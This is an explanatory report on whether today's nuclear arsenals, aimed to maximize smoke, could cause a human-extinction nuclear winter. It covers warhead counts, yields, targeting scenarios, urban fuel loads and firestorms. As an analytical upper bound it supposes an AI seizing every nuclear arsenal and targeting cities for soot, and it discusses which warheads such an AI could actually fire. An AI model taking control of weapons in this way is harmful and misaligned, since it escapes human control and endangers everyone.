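# Could today's nuclear arsenals, aimed to make the most smoke, cause a nuclear winter that ends humanity?

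## The question and the chain from warheads to extinction

Nuclear winter is the long spell of cold and darkness that could follow a nuclear war. Explosions over cities start large fires, which produce soot. If the column of hot smoke is strong enough, some of the soot rises into the stratosphere, the dry, stable layer of air above the weather, where no rain washes it out. There it spreads around the globe and absorbs sunlight. Less light reaches the ground, the ground cools, rainfall drops and crops fail for several years, even in countries that took no part in the war. Scientists have studied this sequence for more than four decades. They largely agree that a great mass of soot in the stratosphere would cool the planet, but Ross (2025) reports in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* that they disagree about whether that much soot would get there.

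Most nuclear winter studies start from a war that states fight for military reasons. For an upper bound, suppose instead that an artificial intelligence (AI) controlled every nuclear arsenal in the world, roughly 12,000 warheads, and ignored military plans, aiming at whatever burns best to make as much smoke as possible. Could the resulting winter kill every human being?

This supposition limits the question to how much harm smoke from the existing weapons could do, and leaves aside how an AI could come to control them. If even the smokiest use of all the warheads would leave people alive, then no human war plan or accident with the same weapons could cause extinction through smoke. If that use might kill everyone, extinction would remain possible, but nobody would yet have shown it to be likely.

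Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, makes the same supposition in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* and judges that some people would probably survive. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* objects that an AI in control would have no need to hurry and could kill the survivors later by other means. That may be so, but the supposition here covers only one use of the arsenals and the effects of its smoke, not what an AI might do later.

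### Where the idea came from

In 1975 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences concluded that a nuclear war could throw up about as much dust and smoke as a large volcanic eruption, and that the effects on climate would probably stay within normal variations. Paul Crutzen, a Dutch atmospheric scientist who had recently collected smoke from burning forests in Brazil, thought the panel had focused on dust and underestimated smoke, according to *Wintry Doom* (2022), a history from the American Institute of Physics. In 1982 he and John Birks argued that forest fires after a nuclear war could darken the sky over much of the Northern Hemisphere. Robock, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *How fear of nuclear winter has helped save the world, so far*, point out that Crutzen and Birks did not say whether the ground would cool or warm. Turco, Toon and colleagues (1983), in *Nuclear winter*, a paper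 known as TTAPS after its five authors' initials, recognized that burning cities and industrial areas would make even more smoke than forests and that the soot would rise into the stratosphere. They calculated that land temperatures would stay below freezing for months, but their model was a single column of air with no ocean to moderate the cold. Soviet scientists found a similar result the same year with a simple three-dimensional model. In 1986 the climatologist Stephen Schneider and a co-author argued that a ruinous "nuclear fall" was more likely than an apocalyptic winter, and researchers have continued to debate the severity since.

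### The links of the chain

The chain begins with a warhead's yield, the energy of its explosion. Physicists express yield as the amount of TNT that would release the same energy, in kilotons (kt, thousands of tons) or megatons (Mt, millions of tons). The Hiroshima bomb had a yield of about 15 kt. Heat and blast start fires around the explosion, and the fuel load, the mass of burnable material per unit of ground area, limits how much they can burn. Papers usually give fuel load in kilograms per square metre, though some use grams per square centimetre (1 g/cm² is 10 kg/m²). Where fuel is dense and the weather is favourable, separate fires can merge into a firestorm, a mass fire that draws in air from all sides and drives a strong column of hot smoke upward.

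Smoke is a mixture of gases, droplets and solid particles. Soot, or black carbon, is the dark part, and it does most of the cooling at the ground because it absorbs light. A fire's emission factor for soot is the mass of soot it produces per unit mass of fuel burned. Rain and settling remove particles from the lower atmosphere within days or weeks. In the stratosphere, particles can stay for years because the air grows warmer with height, which suppresses vertical mixing, according to the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review for the US Congress. Soot can also rise after the fire has died, through a process called self-lofting. Sunlight heats the soot, the soot heats the air around it, and the warm air rises, carrying the soot with it.

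Up to this point the arithmetic is a single multiplication:

soot injection = area burned × fuel load × share of the fuel that burns × emission factor × share of the soot that reaches the upper atmosphere

The soot injection is the mass of soot that climate models place in the upper atmosphere at the start of a simulation. It is smaller than the mass the fires emit, because some soot never gets that high, so two studies can't be compared directly if one gives the mass injected and the other gives the mass emitted.

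The choice of targets mainly affects this half of the chain. An attacker who targeted areas with dense fuel would raise the fuel load and make firestorms more likely, so more of the soot might reach a great height. The attacker would have much less control over the later links. Once the soot is in the stratosphere, its effects on sunlight, temperature, rainfall and harvests depend on how much of it there is and, to some extent, on the season and latitude of the fires.

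Strategists distinguish counterforce targeting, which aims at military forces such as missile silos and bases, from countervalue targeting, which aims at cities, industry and population. Smoke-maximizing targeting overlaps with countervalue because cities contain a great deal of fuel, but it selects targets only by how much soot they would produce. It is a hypothetical strategy, useful for finding an upper bound.

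### Teragrams and the 150 Tg case

Climate studies measure soot in teragrams (Tg). One teragram is a million tonnes, the weight of a cube of water 100 metres on each side. It is also called a "megatonne", which is easy to confuse with the megaton of explosive yield, so the National Academies use the abbreviation Mt only for yield.

Two assumed smoke injections recur so often in the literature that a newcomer could mistake them for findings. One is 5 Tg, a common figure for a limited or regional war. *Un conflicto nuclear en la frontera entre Ucrania y Rusia* (Piacente, 2026) reports that University of Exeter researchers simulated a nuclear conflict on the Ukraine-Russia border using 5 Tg, so that they could compare their results with other studies of limited war that had used the same figure. The simulation shows what 5 Tg in the stratosphere would do, but it is not evidence that such a war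 would put that much there, because the amount was an input.

The other figure is 150 Tg, the standard severe scenario. Robock and colleagues trace it to the Soviet model of 1983, in which Vladimir Aleksandrov and Georgiy Stenchikov used 150 Tg of smoke, about what a third of the US and Soviet arsenals of the time would have generated. In 2007 Robock's group ran a newer model with the same mass of soot instead of smoke, and in 2019 Joshua Coupe, Robock and others repeated the experiment with a more detailed model. According to the National Academies, only about 30 percent of the smoke in the main TTAPS scenario was black carbon, so 150 Tg of soot is much darker than 150 Tg of that kind of smoke.

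Spread evenly over the whole Earth, 150 Tg of soot would come to about 0.3 grams per square metre, like a pinch of salt spread over a card table. Soot matters more than its weight suggests because so little of it could block so much light. The 150 Tg figure is a modelling convention, not a natural threshold, so an upper bound on the smoke could be lower or higher.

### Billions dead, civilization collapsed, no one left

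The last link in the chain is from failed harvests to deaths, and discussions of it often fail to distinguish three possible outcomes. Billions of people could die. Civilization could collapse, meaning that states, trade, industry and medicine stop working, but many people survive. Or everyone could die, which is the only outcome of the three that is extinction.

The confusion dates back to the origin of the term "nuclear winter". The published abstract of *Nuclear winter*, by Turco and colleagues, ends with a warning that long exposure to cold, darkness and radiation might gravely endanger the "human survivors" of a war, along with other species. In a NASA database, a summary of the same paper reads "many species, including humans, may not survive the war". The abstract assumes that some people would survive at first and describes the danger they would then face. The database summary can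 easily be read as a forecast of extinction, so someone who read only that version would misunderstand the published abstract.

Estimates of the death toll vary enormously. CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), the announcement of a Stanford University lecture by Brian Toon, who co-wrote the TTAPS paper, gives a range from none to the population of the Earth. It suggests that explosions could kill hundreds of millions, and that environmental change and the breakdown of society could kill ten times as many, "approaching the population of the planet". AIP's history puts the toll of a full-scale war in modern models at perhaps half of humanity. Either toll would be unprecedented, but neither estimate shows that nobody would survive. Even a toll "approaching" the planet's population leaves open whether humanity would go extinct or some people would survive the collapse.

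Extinction needs a different kind of evidence because it is a claim about everyone. If 99.99 percent of the world's roughly 8 billion people died, more than 800,000 would remain. Vermeer makes this calculation in Scientific American for a hypothetical disease, but it holds for any cause of death. He adds that a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. His article does not derive that minimum, and a few thousand people scattered in places that never make contact would not be a population in any useful sense. Even so, a tiny surviving fraction could be enough to prevent extinction, since one survivor in a million would be 8,000 people.

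Famine estimates built on national averages are too coarse to show whether small groups would survive. Dividing a country's remaining food among its people can show that most of them would starve, but not that the last fishing village or the last household beside a full grain store would starve too. Anyone who argues for extinction therefore has to show that even the best-placed people on Earth would run out of food or warmth, or would become too few to raise another generation. A single lasting community is enough to refute the claim, but it has to survive both the dark years and what follows, and a remote island having some food does not prove that its people would.

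### The National Academies report of 2025

The broadest recent review of the chain came from the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the US government on science. In the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2021, Congress directed the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy in charge of the US nuclear weapons laboratories, to commission the study, which the National Academies carried out under a contract with the agency. The NNSA's funding is relevant because, according to Ross, scientists at its laboratories, who doubt severe cooling, have long been in dispute with scientists at universities and civilian agencies, who expect it. The committee heard speakers from both camps, including Robock, Toon and researchers from Los Alamos, and mostly declined to rate one camp's studies above the other's.

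Its work had two phases. In the first, members with security clearances examined classified modelling of what the explosions and fires would emit. The second phase, which was open, followed six stages: the use of the weapons, the fires and their emissions, the rise and transport of the smoke, the physical climate, ecosystems, and society. The committee considered effects from weeks to decades after a war. Its task excluded radioactive fallout, which is reasonable for a study of smoke, but the report therefore cannot show whether cold, hunger and radiation together would kill people who might survive each of them alone.

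The committee ran no models of its own and did not connect any scenario of war to an outcome. Its report therefore gives no predicted temperature or death toll, and no conclusion for or against extinction. It describes what researchers do not know. Its general finding, according to the National Academies' summary, is that uncertainty grows along the chain because every stage adds more. Hypothetically, if each of the five factors in the multiplication above were wrong by a factor of two in the same direction, the estimated soot injection would be 32 times too high or too low.

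An upper bound uses a high value for every factor, but those values can be high for two different reasons. An attacker can choose targets with dense fuel, but not the true emission factor of a burning city or how much soot the rain removes on the way up, which have definite values that researchers have not yet determined. Anyone giving a high estimate therefore has to say how much of it comes from the choice of targets and how much from ignorance of these values. The committee found the uncertainty to be relatively greatest in the fires and their emissions, and in the effects on ecosystem services and society. The choice of targets has most of its influence on the fires and emissions, while the effects on ecosystem services and society would determine whether humanity survives.

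To narrow the gaps, the committee recommended that several teams run their models on common scenarios and compare the results. CISAC complained in its October 2026 announcement that no federal agency had yet set up a research programme. A United Nations panel is due to publish a study in 2027. Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects* reports that, at the launch of the American report, the National Academies also asked researchers to focus less on extreme cases and more on the "realm of possible outcomes". The largest scenario the committee proposed for future modelling has 2,000 warheads, about a sixth of those that exist.

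## Today's warheads and what military plans aim them at

That scenario leaves out about 10,000 warheads. Some are due to be dismantled and many more are in storage. A government at war would also hold some back, and would lose others before it could fire them. An AI in control of every arsenal would avoid some but not all of these limits.

### How many warheads there are

Nine countries had an estimated 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026, according to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook. This total includes retired warheads awaiting dismantlement. The military stockpile, meaning the warheads still assigned to armed forces, is 9,745. About 4,000 of those are deployed on missiles or at bases with operational forces. The other 5,700 or so are in central storage and would need some preparation before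 use.

| Country | Deployed | Stored | Military stockpile | Retired | Total inventory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1,796 | 2,604 | 4,400 | 1,020 | 5,420 |
| United States | 1,770 | 1,930 | 3,700 | 1,342 | 5,042 |
| China | 34 | 586 | 620 | – | 620 |
| France | 280 | 10 | 290 | 80 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 120 | 105 | 225 | – | 225 |
| India | 12 | 178 | 190 | – | 190 |
| Pakistan | – | 170 | 170 | – | 170 |
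| Israel | – | 90 | 90 | – | 90 |
| North Korea | – | 60 | 60 | – | 60 |
| World | 4,012 | 5,733 | 9,745 | 2,442 | 12,187 |

(A dash means none, or none known.) Russia and the United States own about 86 percent of the total and nearly all of the 2,100 to 2,200 warheads on high alert, ready for launch at short notice.

*Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), which the Federation of American Scientists has since updated for 2026, gives the same total, but it is not an independent check because the same two researchers lead both counts. A better check is the March 2026 testimony to Congress by the head of US Strategic Command, who said Russia's stockpile held about 4,600 warheads. Kristensen and Korda think the number is closer to 4,400, which is less than 5 percent lower. The American figure is even more certain because the US government declassified its stockpile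 count of 3,748 warheads for September 2023.

Estimates for the smaller arsenals are much less certain. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that Israel has 90 warheads and North Korea about 60, but Israel has produced enough plutonium for 100 to 200, and North Korea may have material for at least 90. Even if Israel had 200 and North Korea 90, the world total would rise by only about 1 percent. So the total is probably right to within several percent, unless the estimates for Russia or the retired warheads are badly wrong. Outsiders will find it harder to keep the estimate that accurate because New START, the last treaty that required Russia and the United States to declare their deployed forces, expired in February 2026.

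### How much yield they carry

Counting warheads equates an 8 kt American submarine warhead with an 800 kt Russian missile warhead. Total yield accounts for this difference, but nobody outside the governments knows it well. It can be estimated roughly from the yearbook chapter, which lists yields for most American, Russian, British and French warhead types. For example, 384 American W88 warheads of 455 kt make 175 Mt, and 1,486 W76-1 warheads of 90 kt make 134 Mt.

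With every adjustable weapon at its highest setting, the American stockpile totals 670 to 780 Mt. Most of the uncertainty comes from 305 bombs for the B-2, a mix of 50 kt and 400 kt types in unstated proportions. Russia's long-range weapons add 530 to 740 Mt, and Britain and France together add about 70 Mt.

The Russian range is wide partly because estimates differ for the warheads of one missile type, the Yars. Kristensen and Korda give their yield as 250 kt each. *Russian nuclear forces, 2026* (2026) lists them at 100 kt with a question mark, although it appeared in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, where the same researchers publish their more detailed findings. Across 612 warheads, the difference is 92 Mt.

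There is little information on the yields of the remaining weapons. Russia's 1,794 short-range warheads have no listed yields. Most of China's newer long-range warheads probably have yields of several hundred kilotons, and a few reach several megatons. If the Russian short-range weapons average 10 to 100 kt, China's warheads 200 to 500 kt, and those of India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea 20 to 50 kt, the world's military stockpile would total roughly 1,400 to 2,100 Mt. Retired warheads would add 350 to 530 Mt if they have the same average yield.

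Norwegian People's Aid, a humanitarian organization that works with the Federation of American Scientists, publishes a yearly survey, the *Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor*. The 2026 edition puts the combined yield of the 9,745 usable warheads at more than that of 135,000 Hiroshima bombs. At 15 kt each, that is about 2,000 Mt, near the top of the range. The average usable warhead would then be ten to fourteen times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

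Total yield is also an imperfect guide to destruction. The distance at which blast reaches a given pressure grows only with the cube root of yield, according to the National Academies, so an explosion eight times as powerful exposes only four times the area to that pressure. Estimating an upper bound on smoke requires both the number of warheads and their yields.

### Why a war would use fewer than exist

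Some studies of nuclear war have assumed that the countries involved would fire everything they had. The National Academies committee thought that about half was more likely. Its reasoning goes back to a 1985 report by the National Research Council, the National Academies' research arm. That report gave four reasons why many weapons would never reach a target:

- enemy attacks would destroy some of them before launch
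- defences would stop others
- some would fail under combat conditions
- governments would keep some in reserve

The new committee added that some missiles, submarines and aircraft are always under maintenance, and that governments would probably escalate in steps, each hoping the other side would stop.

The figure of one half is a rough judgement. The 1985 report claimed only that it should be right to within a factor of two. That range includes the whole arsenal, so one half can't serve as an upper limit even for an ordinary war. The number of warheads also depends on which total is halved. Half of the world's military stockpile is about 4,900 warheads, and half of the total inventory is about 6,100. For its large scenario, the committee took about 1,500 long-range warheads, roughly half of those Russia and the United States had deployed, and added 500 short-range ones.

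Several of these limits exist only because there are rival governments. If one AI controlled every arsenal, no enemy would try to destroy its missiles in their silos. The AI would have no reason to keep a reserve for later bargaining, and there would be no opponent whose surrender might end the war early. Missile defences would matter only if people still operated them.

Mechanical limits would still keep some weapons from being used. The United States, Russia, Britain and France operate 35 ballistic-missile submarines. Kristensen and Korda estimate that about six of these are in long overhauls at any time and carry no weapons, and that one or two more American boats are usually undergoing other maintenance. Of 95 American B-2 and B-52 bombers, 65 counted as nuclear-capable under New START, and only about 50 are normally available. Some missiles and warheads would also fail, though there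 is little public evidence of how many. Britain has not successfully test-launched a Trident missile for more than a decade, although test equipment attached to the missile caused its latest failure, in 2024.

Storage is a much larger obstacle than maintenance. More than half of the military stockpile is in storage, and someone would have to install components in these warheads and load them onto launchers before they could be deployed. The United States has 800 warheads for its land-based missiles but keeps only one on each of 400 missiles. About half of its submarine warheads are ashore. All of Russia's short-range warheads are also in storage, and even after loading, each could reach only targets within its launcher's range. Anyone who controlled launch orders would still need people, or machines able to replace them, to prepare and load these weapons. Retired warheads are even further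 from use because they no longer belong to any force.

An AI that seized control suddenly would therefore have about 4,000 deployed warheads. If one in ten failed, some 3,600 would explode. With enough time and labour, it might be able to fire close to the 9,745 warheads in the military stockpile. The full inventory of about 12,000 is a useful upper bound today, but a poor estimate of how many warheads anyone could actually fire.

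### What current doctrine aims at

Governments publish more about when they might use nuclear weapons than about where they would aim them. Kristensen and Korda write that Russia's latest doctrine, from November 2024, appears to widen the circumstances in which it might use nuclear weapons. China still promises never to use them first. Neither policy specifies targets, and war plans are secret, so anyone modelling a war has to infer the targets from broad statements of strategy and from the weapons themselves.

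The National Academies committee assumed that most warheads would be used against counterforce targets, in which it included command facilities and transport hubs as well as silos and bases. Military planners reason that destroying an enemy's weapons, and its means of making more, leaves it less able to escalate and might force it to stop. The committee added that terms such as countervalue are "considered outdated and inappropriate" under current US strategy.

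Recent weapons suit plans that aim at military targets. A missile that carries several separately aimed warheads can destroy several silos. The US Defense Department says its new B61-13 bomb is intended for "certain harder and large-area military targets". More accurate weapons can also destroy a military target with a smaller explosion.

The case for counterforce is weaker for small arsenals. Britain's stockpile of 225 warheads and France's of 290 are far too small to disarm Russia, which has 4,400. Both countries presumably threaten to retaliate against something other than Russia's missile force, and North Korea presumably does the same with the United States. "Current doctrine" in the scientific literature therefore mainly means how American analysts expect the two largest nuclear powers to fight.

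### The National Academies' scenarios

The committee turned these assumptions into four scenarios for other researchers to model. It counted a population centre of more than 100,000 people as an urban area. The yields below are its warhead numbers multiplied by its rounded yield classes.

| Scenario | Warheads | In or next to urban areas | Outside urban areas | Yield in or next to urban areas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
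| Large (US–Russia) | 2,000 | 400 (20%) | 1,600 | 88 of 815 Mt (11%) |
| Moderate (US–China) | 400 | 180 (45%) | 220 | 84 of 154 Mt (55%) |
| Regional (India–Pakistan) | 150 | 20 (13%) | 130 | 0.4 of 3 Mt (13%) |
| Single demonstration | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In the large scenario, all the explosions occur between 20 and 70 degrees north. One warhead in five explodes in or next to an urban area, but these warheads carry only about a ninth of the total yield because the largest ones explode elsewhere. The scenario includes 390 warheads of 1 Mt, all outside urban areas, whereas the largest American or Russian warhead with a listed yield in the yearbook chapter is 800 kt. The committee noted that its yield classes were rounded and did not necessarily match any real stockpile. These classes make the scenario's average yield per warhead unusually high. It uses about a fifth of the world's military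 stockpile by number, but roughly two-fifths to three-fifths of its yield.

The moderate scenario has a fifth as many warheads as the large one, yet nearly the same yield explodes in or next to urban areas, 84 Mt against 88 Mt. If cities supply most of the smoke, a war between the United States and China could produce nearly as much smoke as a much larger war between the United States and Russia, because of where the committee placed the warheads. Readers could not see this in a study that reports only how many weapons explode.

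Earlier studies used urban shares that the committee called similar to its own. In the TTAPS paper of 1983, 20 percent of the targets were in urban or industrial areas, and the 1985 National Research Council report aimed 28 percent of its weapons at urban sites. But the 1985 report considered a much larger war, in which 25,100 weapons exploded with a total yield of up to 8,500 Mt. About 7,000 of them would have struck urban sites, compared with 400 in the large scenario of 2025. Those 7,000 are more warheads than either Russia or the United States has today.

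### Would counterforce spare the cities?

Defenders of the counterforce assumption rightly point out that most silos and many bases are away from large towns, and that modern weapons are more accurate and less powerful than those of the Cold War. The committee expected this to reduce the damage to civilian buildings near military targets.

Though less powerful, the 400 warheads used in or next to urban areas in the large scenario still average 220 kt, nearly fifteen times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. An air base on the edge of a city may be a purely military target, but the effects of an explosion that size would reach beyond the base. Command facilities and transport hubs also count as counterforce targets, and many of them are in cities because governments, ports and railways are there.

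The committee's definition of "outside urban areas" also includes some strikes that would burn towns, such as a strike on a base beside a town of 80,000 people. The committee assumed that such places had less fuel per square metre than cities, but its description of them includes heavy industry, forests and farmland, all of which can burn.

Governments also would not have to follow their stated plans. A strike on missile silos makes sense only while the missiles are inside. Russia and the United States keep missiles on alert so they can launch them before incoming warheads arrive, and China appears to be developing the same ability. If the side under attack launched on warning, the counterforce strike would hit empty silos. The attacker would then have to find different targets for its surviving submarine missiles or leave them unused. Peacetime strategy documents are little help in predicting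 which it would choose.

The committee attached no probability to any of its scenarios. It said the number of warheads might be more than double its figures or less than half, and recommended that experts develop a fuller set of scenarios with a realistic mix of urban and non-urban targets. In its three scenarios with more than one explosion, the urban share already ranges from 13 to 45 percent. Counterforce doctrine is a reason to expect fewer warheads on cities than in a deliberate attack on the population, but it doesn't establish how many would hit cities or guarantee that none would.

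An AI that set out to make smoke would have far more warheads to aim at cities than the 400 used on them in the large scenario. The world's military stockpile has 24 times as many warheads, and the total inventory has 30 times as many. The stockpile's total yield is roughly 16 to 24 times the 88 Mt used on cities in the scenario. The smoke would not necessarily increase in proportion, because a second warhead adds little where the first has already burned the fuel.

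## How much soot a burning city produces

A nuclear explosion starts a city fire, but most of the heat comes from the city. Toon, Turco and colleagues (2007), in *Atmospheric effects and societal consequences of regional scale nuclear conflicts*, estimated that the fires at Hiroshima released more than 1,000 times as much heat as the bomb. To estimate the soot from such a fire, the National Academies use a formula that scientists developed for burning forests and grassland. It is the multiplication given earlier, without the share of the soot that reaches the upper atmosphere:

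soot emitted = area burned × fuel load × fraction consumed × emission factor

According to Pittock, Ackerman and colleagues (1986), in *Environmental Consequences of Nuclear War Volume I*, the National Research Council assumed in its 1985 report that urban land held 40 kg of fuel per square metre and that three quarters of it would burn. It also assumed that 4 percent of the burned fuel would become smoke and that a fifth of the smoke would be soot, or 8 grams of soot per kilogram of fuel burned. On these assumptions, a fire covering one square kilometre would burn 30,000 of the 40,000 tonnes of fuel there and emit 240 tonnes of soot.

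Researchers dispute all of these values, though their totals can still agree. In 1984 Paul Crutzen and two co-authors assumed that a large war would burn only 2.7 billion tonnes of urban fuel, little more than a third of the council's 7.5 billion. But they assumed that each kilogram of fuel would produce twice as much soot and that rain would remove less of it, so both studies estimated 30 Tg of soot in the atmosphere.

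### Counting the fuel

Toon and his co-authors estimated fuel from an inventory of all the flammable material in the developed world around 1980, about 11,400 Tg, most of it wood. Dividing by the 1.1 billion people who lived there gave roughly 11 tonnes per person, give or take 4. They then assumed that fuel in a city rises in proportion to population density. This assumption is crude, but it allows fuel to be estimated worldwide from population maps, when fuel surveys cover only a few cities.

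A year later Toon, Robock and Turco (2008), in *Environmental consequences of nuclear war*, added a constant:

fuel in tonnes per km² = 11 × people per km² + 8,000

A district with 5,000 people per square kilometre would therefore hold 63,000 tonnes of fuel, or 63 kg/m².

In a bottom-up survey in 1991, Brian Bush and colleagues estimated the fuel in American buildings and their contents by type of land use. According to the National Academies, they found that residential buildings held 134 kg of fuel per square metre of ground they covered. Those buildings cover only about a tenth of residential land, so the average across that land was 13 kg/m². The averages were 24 kg/m² for commercial land and 44 kg/m² for industrial land. For American cities as a whole, they estimated 14 to 21 kg/m², about a third or less of what the 2008 rule gives for the district above.

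Much of that gap comes from comparing different kinds of areas. Toon and colleagues point out that Bush's group wanted averages for the large areas that high-yield weapons would burn around medium-sized cities, which include a lot of suburb. The same researchers found 90 kg/m² in one dense housing district.

The rule of 11 tonnes of fuel per person can also be checked against individual cities. San Jose, California, had about 1,370 people per square kilometre in 1980, so the rule gives a fuel load of 15 kg/m², close to the 13.4 kg/m² found by a survey. The constant added to the rule in 2008 raises the estimate to 23 kg/m², which is more than two thirds too high. The parts of Hamburg that burned in 1943 had about 20,000 people per square kilometre. The rule without the constant gives 220 kg/m² there, and published estimates range from 120 to 470 kg/m².

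The constant, which comes from a line fitted to Bush's data, causes a second problem. In 2007 Toon's group thought it roughly matched the trees and other vegetation in cities. But the 2008 formula converts this fuel into soot at the same rate as all the other fuel, which adds about 130 tonnes of soot per square kilometre. At the National Academies' emission factor for forest fires, the same mass of vegetation would produce about 4 tonnes. The error would matter little in a crowded district, but at 1,000 people per square kilometre the constant makes up 42 percent of the estimated fuel.

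Fuel per person also varies within a city. In a 2021 study of Washington, DC, Frishcosy and colleagues found between 3.2 and 37.9 tonnes per person, depending on the type of land use. Toon's 11 tonnes could be right for a whole city but off by a factor of more than three for a single district. Many of these errors would cancel out if entire cities burned, but they might not if only a few square kilometres of each city burned.

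*COMBUST* (Uhl, Cook and colleagues, 2025), whose co-authors include Toon and Robock, begins to replace the rule of a fixed amount of fuel per person with a map. According to the paper, the rule is too simple because building materials differ from place to place, plastics have become more common, and fuel per person varies with density, wealth and culture. The map divides the contiguous United States into squares 250 metres wide and estimates the burnable mass of buildings, their contents and personal vehicles in each. It should make the American figures much better, though the estimates for contents are based on property records of floor area and building use, not on inspections. The amount of fuel in the rest of the world's cities remains as uncertain as before.

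### Fuel in Asian cities

Fire engineers have surveyed a number of buildings in Asia, but they measure fuel per square metre of floor, while the emission equation uses fuel per square metre of land. If five-storey blocks cover 30 percent of a neighbourhood, each square metre of land has an average of 1.5 square metres of floor, so a floor load of 30 kg/m² becomes 45 kg/m² of land. With single-storey houses on a tenth of the land, the same floor load comes to only 3 kg/m².

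Asian offices don't appear to hold much less fuel per square meter of floor than Western ones. For offices, the National Academies list averages of 19 kg/m² in Kanpur, India, 32 kg/m² in Islamabad and 49 kg/m² in Hong Kong, where the figure covers small and medium-sized offices. Toon and colleagues cite an estimate of 14 to 19 kg/m² for the World Trade Center towers in New York, though the load could have been as high as 46 kg/m² if the offices held a lot of paper. For homes, the National Academies list averages of 30 kg/m² in Kanpur and 25 kg/m² in the Yangtze River Delta.

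Fuel per person is probably lower in poorer cities, because people there have fewer possessions and less space. Toon's group estimated the difference from indirect measures. People in large cities of the developing world had about 0.38 times as many vehicles as people in rich ones and produced about half as much solid waste. From these and similar ratios, the group concluded in 2007 that fuel per person was probably about half the level in developed countries. The formula they published in 2008 sets the ratio to 1, even though they applied it to India, Pakistan and China. If one half was right, the formula gives twice as much soot as it should for those countries. But the ratios date from around 2000, and China in particular has become far richer since. One half is probably too low for Chinese cities today, though nobody has surveyed enough of them to say by how much.

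### How fires start and how far they reach

A nuclear explosion gives off an intense flash of heat, which can last about ten seconds for a 1 Mt weapon and ignites materials such as paper and fabric. The blast wave then starts more fires by breaking gas lines and damaging equipment. These secondary fires reportedly played a large part at Hiroshima, where firefighters could do little because the bomb had killed many of them, destroyed most of their equipment and damaged the water system.

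The area exposed to a given amount of heat grows roughly in proportion to a weapon's yield, at least for smaller weapons, so it grows faster than the area exposed to a given blast pressure. Toon and colleagues used this scaling and the 13 km² that burned at Hiroshima to estimate that a 100 kt explosion would burn about 87 km². Earlier studies by Turco's group in 1983 and the National Research Council in 1985 both assumed 250 km² per megaton, which would be only 25 km² for the same weapon.

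Much of this difference comes from how much heat each group thought a mass fire needs. The council set the threshold at 20 calories per square centimetre, which matches Nagasaki, where complete burnout took about that much. But the threshold may have been too high, because Pittock and colleagues report that at Hiroshima everything burned out wherever the heat exceeded 7 calories per square centimetre.

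### Why Nagasaki burned differently

Fires were widespread in Hiroshima within half an hour of the explosion. They merged into a firestorm that was most violent from about 11 a.m. to 3 p.m. Nagasaki also burned, but whether that fire was a firestorm isn't entirely settled. The National Academies name only Hamburg, Dresden and Hiroshima as wartime firestorms on which researchers generally agree. Stephen Welch, a fire engineer at the University of Edinburgh, describes both atomic bombings as firestorms in an interview on Fire Science Show's *How fires can lead to a nuclear winter?* (2026).

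Terrain explains part of the difference. A hill shields the buildings behind it from the flash, so fewer catch fire at the same time, and a firestorm needs many fires burning at once over a wide area. Where no hills blocked the flash, Nagasaki burned out completely at about 10 calories per square centimetre, much closer to the value at Hiroshima. With only two cities to compare, nobody can say how much of the remaining difference was due to wind, the density of buildings or something else.

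Other wartime fires add more cases but little certainty. In 1965 Rodden and colleagues concluded that a firestorm needs at least 39 kg of fuel per square metre, half the buildings burning at once, light winds and a burning area of more than 1.3 km². *Upper Atmosphere Smoke Injection from Large Areal Fires* (2020) cites a similar minimum of 40 kg/m², based on observations of more than 60 fires started by incendiary bombs in the Second World War.

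The fuel threshold is weaker than it looks. Rodden's group estimated that Hiroshima had 39 kg/m² and then adopted that number as the minimum. It shows that a firestorm occurred at about that fuel load, if the estimate is right, but it doesn't show that one is impossible below it. The estimate may also be wrong. When Toon's group calculated the heat of the Hiroshima fires, they assumed 160 kg/m², four times as much. (With 39 kg/m², the fires would still have released about 300 times as much heat as the bomb.)

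The average American city in Bush's survey has only about half the threshold amount of fuel or less, so it matters a great deal whether the threshold is real. If it is, firestorms would be limited to the denser districts, and the rest would burn as conflagrations, large fires with a front that moves with the wind. Most climate studies assume that every explosion causes a firestorm. The National Academies call this unlikely, but it is a reasonable assumption for an upper bound, since no one has shown that a city below the threshold can't have a firestorm.

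The type of fire affects both how much area burns and how much of the fuel there is consumed. A firestorm's inward winds keep it from spreading, but it burns nearly all the fuel inside it. A conflagration leaves more fuel unburned but can spread well beyond the area where it started. In a 2019 study, Toon and colleagues assumed that a firestorm would burn all the fuel in the area first set alight and a conflagration would burn half of it.

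### Would a modern city burn as well?

The cities that burned in the 1940s may not show how modern ones would burn. Hiroshima was built largely of wood, while many large cities today are mostly concrete, brick and steel, and building codes require materials and layouts that slow the spread of fire. Toon and colleagues acknowledge that about two thirds of the buildings in Tehran are unreinforced masonry with little wood in them. Collapsed concrete can also bury the fuel. According to the National Academies, rubble might reduce the initial fires by 30 to 40 percent in some cases, and in areas built mainly of concrete it could greatly reduce the share of fuel that burns.

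Concrete buildings are still full of things that burn. In the Kanpur offices, furniture, paper and other movable contents made up 88 percent of the fuel, so replacing a wooden frame with concrete would have removed little of it. Taller buildings also hold more fuel on the same land, because each storey adds its own contents. Welch asks what a threshold of 40 kg per square metre can mean for a building with 50 storeys. Larger homes also raise the fuel per person, but they spread it over more land where cities grow outward.

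Both arguments may be right, because concrete lowers the share of the fuel that burns, while taller buildings and more possessions raise the total amount of fuel. Earlier studies assumed that from 19 to 75 percent of urban fuel would burn. The National Academies call these values highly uncertain, because few data exist on how much of the fuel city fires consume.

### How much soot each kilogram makes

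Soot forms inside a flame, where heat strips hydrogen from the fuel's molecules and the remaining carbon clumps into tiny spheres. According to Pittock and colleagues, spheres that escape the flame are too cool to burn, so they survive as soot. Smouldering fires are not hot enough to make much soot. The emission factor therefore depends on both the material and how it burns.

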